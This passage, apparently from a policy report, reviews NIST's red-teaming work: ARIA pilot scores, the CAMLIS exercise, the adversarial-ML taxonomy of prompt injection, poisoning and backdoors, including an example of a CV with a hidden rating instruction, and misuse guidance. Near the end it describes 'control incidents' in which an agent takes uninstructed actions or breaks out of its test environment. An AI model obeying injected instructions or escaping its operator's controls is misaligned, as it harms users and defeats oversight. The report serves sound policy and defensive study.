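| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

A different method sets the overall score in each column. With red teaming alone, B would have scored 3.55 and C 3.39.

Field testers gave B 0.0 for revealing spoilers and 5.00, its highest score, for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. The red teamers' questionnaire had no question about whether the application was helpful, so their answers could not have shown this directly.

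C's score is harder to interpret. Annotators of the scripted tests gave the application 9.00 for failing to operate as claimed, yet field testers were fairly content with it. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. They also warn that the high scores come from small samples.

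Taking the highest score is cautious because a good result from one method cannot offset a bad result from another. Similarly, under the AI RMF, strong security does not make up for unfairness. The drawback is that the method with the least evidence can determine the result, as may have happened with C.

NIST points out that scores cannot be compared across columns, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. The meal planner's 6.30 does not show that it is riskier than the travel planner. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, so some of the smaller gaps within a column may be noise.

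The red-teaming score also does not measure how easily testers broke an application. For A, guardrail violations are one of eight annotated items that together make up half the score, so violations count for a sixteenth of it. Testers' reports of successful attacks count for a quarter. More than two thirds of the score comes from other things, such as whether the dialogue sounded natural.

The guardrail item alone is closer to the purpose of red teaming. Annotators scored it higher in red teaming than in field testing for all three applications: 3.87 against 3.42 for A, 5.40 against 3.26 for B, and 4.24 against 2.50 for C. This is what one would expect if adversarial testers bring out failures that ordinary users meet less often. The scores are only weak evidence because there were so few field testers, but they fit NIST's view that the two methods are suited to different questions.

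### Did the pilot test for bias?

NIST had intended to score fairness directly. Its *ARIA Program Overview* shows an example result with four dimensions: valid and reliable, safe, accessible and inclusive, and "fair and harmful bias managed". The published pilot scores cover only the first. The pilot addressed bias through its Meal Planner scenario, which the evaluators scored for validity and reliability, as they did the other two scenarios.

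A meal plan that breaks a dietary rule is arguably relevant to bias, because some dietary rules belong to religious or cultural groups and others to people with a medical condition. If a planner handles vegetarian diets well but keeps putting pork gelatine in halal menus, Muslim users get worse service. The Profile's definition of harmful bias includes this kind of unequal performance.

A single broken rule shows that the planner failed one user, but it does not establish any of this. A planner that breaks every diet's rules equally often is unreliable without being biased in this sense, so evaluators would need failure rates for each diet to find a disparity. If 20 of 200 halal menus broke the rules and only 4 of 200 vegetarian menus did, the evaluators would have something to investigate, though they would still have to ask whether halal rules are harder to apply. The red teamers in the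 pilot were looking for any violation they could get, and 19 field testers are too few to compare groups.

A deeper difficulty is that an application does well in Meal Planner by treating users differently according to the requirements they state. In many cases of bias, the application should instead ignore a difference between users. Danielle's name should not affect which jobs the careers chatbot suggests, and she never asked it to take her name into account. An application could therefore follow every dietary instruction and still steer women towards clerical work.

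TV Spoilers, the stand-in for security, has a similar weakness. The user sets the rule and benefits from it, whereas a rule against giving out weapons instructions comes from the developer and works against the user who wants them. Developers also train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, and few would put the same effort into protecting TV plots. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues treated the match between each scenario and its real risk as something NIST still had to establish in each round of evaluation. The pilot demonstrated a way of testing for both kinds of harm, but the value of its substitutes as evidence remains uncertain, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

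### The exercise at CAMLIS

While the ARIA pilot was still running, some of its best red teamers went on to the CAMLIS exercise of October 24–26, 2024. Kennedy and colleagues describe the targets as office software built on generative AI. Among other things, the systems produced video from text and answered questions about a set of documents. Their owners had applied to take part.

The exercise combined the two scopes. It tested the Profile's risk categories and was also meant to assess the vulnerabilities of each model and the security of its provider. According to The Decoder, the testers found 139 ways to get around the systems' safeguards.

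Kennedy and colleagues do not say which categories the testers found too vague, but the complaint is understandable. "Harmful bias or homogenization" is a much less clear target for a red team than ARIA's "Do not suggest nuts to this user." ARIA's designers made their risks testable by turning them into concrete rules, but this moved the tests away from the harms that people worry about. The CAMLIS testers started with the harms and had to decide for themselves what counted as a failure. A developer who wants to red-team for bias would probably do best to write specific rules about the real harm, such as a rule that a careers chatbot must not change its advice when only the applicant's name changes.

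The government's report on the exercise might have helped with this, but it was never published. Unnamed sources told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. Developers who adopted the Profile's risk categories therefore did not get to see the evidence on which categories a red team could use.

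## 2025 to 2026: The attack taxonomy and the shift towards security testing

While the Generative AI Profile and ARIA brought bias into red teaming, NIST also published guidance that dealt only with attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which NIST numbered AI 100-2, sorts attacks on AI systems into a taxonomy. The first edition came out in January 2024 and the second in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, so every entry in the taxonomy involves someone who wants the system to fail.

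### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five features:

- **type of system:** predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, or generative AI
- **stage of the life cycle:** for example, during training or after release
- **the attacker's goals:** which property of the system the attacker wants to violate
- **the attacker's capabilities:** what the attacker can reach or control, such as training data or prompts
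- **the attacker's knowledge:** how much the attacker knows about the model and its training

In the earlier careers chatbot example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to rate the candidate as outstanding. The chatbot is a generative system already in use. The attacker wants a false rating, controls one document that the chatbot reads, and needs to know almost nothing about how the company trained the model. The taxonomy classes this attack as prompt injection and, because it corrupts the output, as a violation of the system's integrity.

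For the second edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added a numbered index of attack classes. In simplified form it looks like this:

| Category | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: stopping or slowing the system | Poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; prompt injection |
| Integrity: corrupting its output | Evasion; poisoning, including backdoors | Poisoning, including backdoors; prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
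| Privacy: exposing data or the model | Data reconstruction; membership and property inference; model extraction | Data and prompt extraction; membership inference; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse: getting prohibited help from the system | – | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain: tampering with a component before it reaches the user | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

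Poisoning means tampering with a model or its training data, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in this way. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. Researchers have used altered images to make self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and to make a vision system mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. (NIST's online record for the second edition by Vassilev and colleagues notes an error on the page where the index begins, so some entries for predictive AI may change.)

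The second edition mainly adds material on generative AI and the software around it. The first edition concentrated on attacks through a model's public interface and left attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. The second considers more of the wider system, including models that can read private data or use tools to act in the real world. New sections cover the security of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with such tools) and benchmarks for measuring vulnerability to attack. Two of its authors came from government testing bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute.

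On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft third edition that focuses on attacks on agents and includes a separate index of them. The public can comment until December 18.

### Where bias falls

The executive summaries of the two editions exclude different problems. In the first, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "data or algorithm biases" can harm an AI system, but exclude them, even where an adversary might exploit them, because they "are not intentional attacks". In the second, Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that make a system fail when nobody is attacking it. They give "inaccuracy" as the only example and no longer mention bias. Neither summary mentions red teaming.

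Politics may have influenced the change, since the second edition appeared early in the new administration. The new wording also makes technical sense because it defines the scope by how a failure comes about, which allows it to include an attacker who exploits an existing bias. For example, the second edition would arguably cover someone who provoked a company's chatbot into racist answers to embarrass the company, although the first edition would have excluded the underlying bias.

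Neither edition covers ordinary bias. Suppose the careers chatbot suggests management posts to Daniel and clerical work to Danielle. The taxonomy covers this as poisoning if somebody tampered with the training data to cause it, but not if the model learned the pattern from decades of real hiring records. Danielle gets the same bad advice either way, and a tester who sees only the advice can't tell which happened.

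This choice of what to study implies nothing about which harm is worse. The taxonomy's concepts of security, resilience and robustness come from the AI RMF, where fairness is a separate characteristic with its own tests. In a presentation on the subject, Vassilev showed all seven trustworthiness characteristics together, including security and the mitigation of harmful bias. The taxonomy also does not recommend how much risk an organization or society should accept.

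The boundary still matters in practice because NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and guides on AI security. A security team that used the index as its complete test plan would look for hidden instructions and leaked CVs, but would have no reason to send the same question twice under two names.

### Guidance on deliberate misuse

In the taxonomy, the AI system is usually the victim. NIST's guidance on dual-use foundation models, numbered AI 800-1, is mainly about people who use a working model to hurt others. NIST released a first draft in July 2024. The second, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared in January 2025. It covers deliberate harm to public safety or national security, such as:

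- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyberattacks
- sexual images of children, and intimate images of real people who did not consent

The draft excludes accidental harm and refers readers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile for risks it does not address. The third item on the list, intimate images made without consent, complicates the usual division between security and social harm. These images cause social harm by most accounts, but the Institute includes them because somebody deliberately makes them, which is not true of biased job advice.

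In the draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute quotes the executive order's instruction to help developers "conduct AI red-teaming tests" and presents the guidance as consistent with that order. Testing fits most naturally under the fourth of the draft's seven objectives, measuring the misuse risk of releasing a model. The other six are to identify potential misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorized access, mitigate the risk before release, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how the developer manages it.

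The Institute acknowledges that the measurement is hard. A developer may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge of a real attacker. Realistic tests can be dangerous or unethical, since a tester might have to make a volatile substance or harm a real person to see whether the model's help was good enough. Inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that disappears under more realistic conditions. These limits weaken one argument for a narrow scope, which is that success in a security test is fairly easy to judge. A tester can see immediately that a model has answered a forbidden question about pathogens, but it is much harder to find out whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon.

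The guidance also covers marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose a red team gets a model to describe a hazardous process that is already in public textbooks. The team has found a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the marginal risk may be close to zero. To measure it, evaluators need to compare people who use the model with people who have only the textbooks.

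The guidance was still a draft later in 2025, when ExecutiveGov listed "Draft NIST AI 800-1" among the documents that NIST planned to use for new security guidance. NIST returned to the measurement problem in November 2026, when it asked for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

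### CISA's case for treating AI like other software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out its own position in 2024, when Spring and Bawa defined AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They treat it as a subset of AI TEVV, which they place within the older practice of software testing. Requiring a third party makes their definition narrower than the Playbook's, which also accepts independent staff.

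Spring and Bawa answer three reasons for thinking that AI needs a separate approach:

1. **AI can endanger people.** So can other software. In 1986 flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are hard to reproduce.
2. **AI may fail in unfamiliar situations.** Engineers already test automatic brakes against slippery roads, unexpected pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely.
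3. **AI is unpredictable.** Conventional programs can be too. In 2021 a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that a change of one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of a machine.

They conclude that testing AI requires new tools and benchmarks but not a drastically different method, and that organizations would waste time and money by building a parallel testing process.

If no amount of testing can establish that an AI system is secure, that is a reason to keep testing it after release, as TEVV already requires. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of continuous monitoring and updating. This limit does not separate AI from other software. Spring and Bawa had already accepted a similar one for ordinary programs, citing Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can determine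 the non-trivial properties of every program in advance.

A better objection is that all of Spring and Bawa's examples involve an obvious failure. Nobody disputes that a radiotherapy machine should not give a fatal dose, or that a stranger should not control a web server. Software testers usually check a system against a written requirement. For many social harms, people have to agree on the requirement first, and the developer may not be the best person to write it. Spring and Bawa do not discuss bias. They take their definition of safety from NIST, which limits it to human life, health, property and the environment, so biased job advice would normally count as neither a safety nor a security failure.

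CISA's approach works much better once somebody has settled the rule. If the company decides that the careers chatbot must give Daniel and Danielle the same advice, its engineers can run hundreds of paired prompts after every update, just as they would check for the return of an old software bug. The approach is therefore more useful for repeatedly testing for known biases than for discovering which biases to test for.

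### What changed formally in 2025

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the order's definition of AI red teaming and its rule that developers report red-team results to the government. It did not withdraw NIST's publications. Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance* explains that NIST had issued four documents under the order on July 26, 2024, three of them final. These included the Generative AI Profile, which was voluntary and did not depend on the reporting rule.

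On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the Plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI RMF. The Plan listed this instruction under its aim of protecting free speech and American values.

By late 2026 the main documents stood as follows:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
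| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Still available; revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile | Still listed by NIST in 2026 |
| AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 100-2 | Second edition, March 2025; draft of a successor, November 2026 |

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page stated in 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised" but offered no revised draft, so NIST has not yet shown how a new version would treat bias. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited on September 30, 2026, still linked to the framework.

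The effect on red teaming depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. AI RMF 1.0 has no passage on red teaming to delete. Its explicit reference to diversity, equity and inclusion is in GOVERN 3, which concerns the workforce that manages AI risks. Removing that reference would mainly affect advice about who assesses a system. A narrow revision could leave in place MEASURE 2.11, which calls for organizations to evaluate fairness and bias.

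A broad revision might treat fairness between groups as a DEI topic and remove MEASURE 2.11 as well. The Generative AI Profile's most detailed suggestion for bias red teaming, MS-2.11-002, would then have no parent subcategory in the AI RMF. The Profile also has risk categories for information integrity and environmental impacts. As NIST describes it, the instruction names only the AI RMF, but a companion document would be awkward to use if it kept whole categories that the main framework had dropped.

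The free-speech argument has some force for misinformation. Officials can be wrong about what is false, and a developer who wants the government's approval may suppress lawful opinions to be safe. The argument is weaker for bias, because some bias is statistical error. A chatbot that underrates a qualified warehouse manager gives bad advice, whatever one thinks of diversity programs. Comparing answers to matched prompts can also reveal political bias, so a government that worries about ideology in AI has a reason to keep such tests.

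### What NIST has worked on since

NIST's output has changed more than its formal framework. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and much of NIST's new work on AI concerns security:

- **Control overlays**, which are sets of security measures for particular kinds of AI system. In May 2026 Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that CAISI was helping to develop them.
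- **A cybersecurity profile.** NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from December, is about managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and finding opportunities in the technology.
- **Incident management.** More than 400 people attended a workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the resulting report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

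The overlays show how a narrow scope can pass from one document to the next. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST planned to base them partly on the attack taxonomy, the misuse draft and SP 800-218A. SP 800-218A is the source of the glossary definition of AI red teaming that leaves out harmful and discriminatory outputs. An organization that relied on the overlays alone could therefore see red teaming described only as a search for flaws and vulnerabilities.

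Not all of the new work is about security. In April 2026, NIST outlined a planned AI RMF profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, who are considering AI tools. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a program that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST's publications are also an imperfect guide to its priorities, since they do not show how much money or staff time it gives to each subject.

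The newest documents use different vocabulary because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using "AI" in December. NIST's center now publishes as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently a new name for CAISI, but the new vocabulary does not by itself change what anyone tests.

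The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) attacked the secrecy and said the idea of an initial government review was more or less the same as the Biden administration's 2023 plan. Keeping particular attack methods secret is easy to defend, because publishing them could help attackers. Publishing a list of the kinds of harm the government tests for would carry much less risk, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers bias.

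Security work has meanwhile expanded to cover incidents that no attacker causes. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies explained that agents' autonomy and advanced hacking abilities raise problems that traditional cybersecurity does not fully cover. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it.

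An agent that breaks out of its test environment on its own therefore counts as a control incident, although the attack taxonomy focuses on adversaries and does not obviously cover it. The agencies clearly consider such failures worth detecting, so the absence of an attacker is not a sufficient reason to leave Danielle's case out of testing. Supporters of a narrow scope need a different argument, for example that a runaway agent could do more damage, or that people agree more readily on what counts as a security breach than on what counts as bias.
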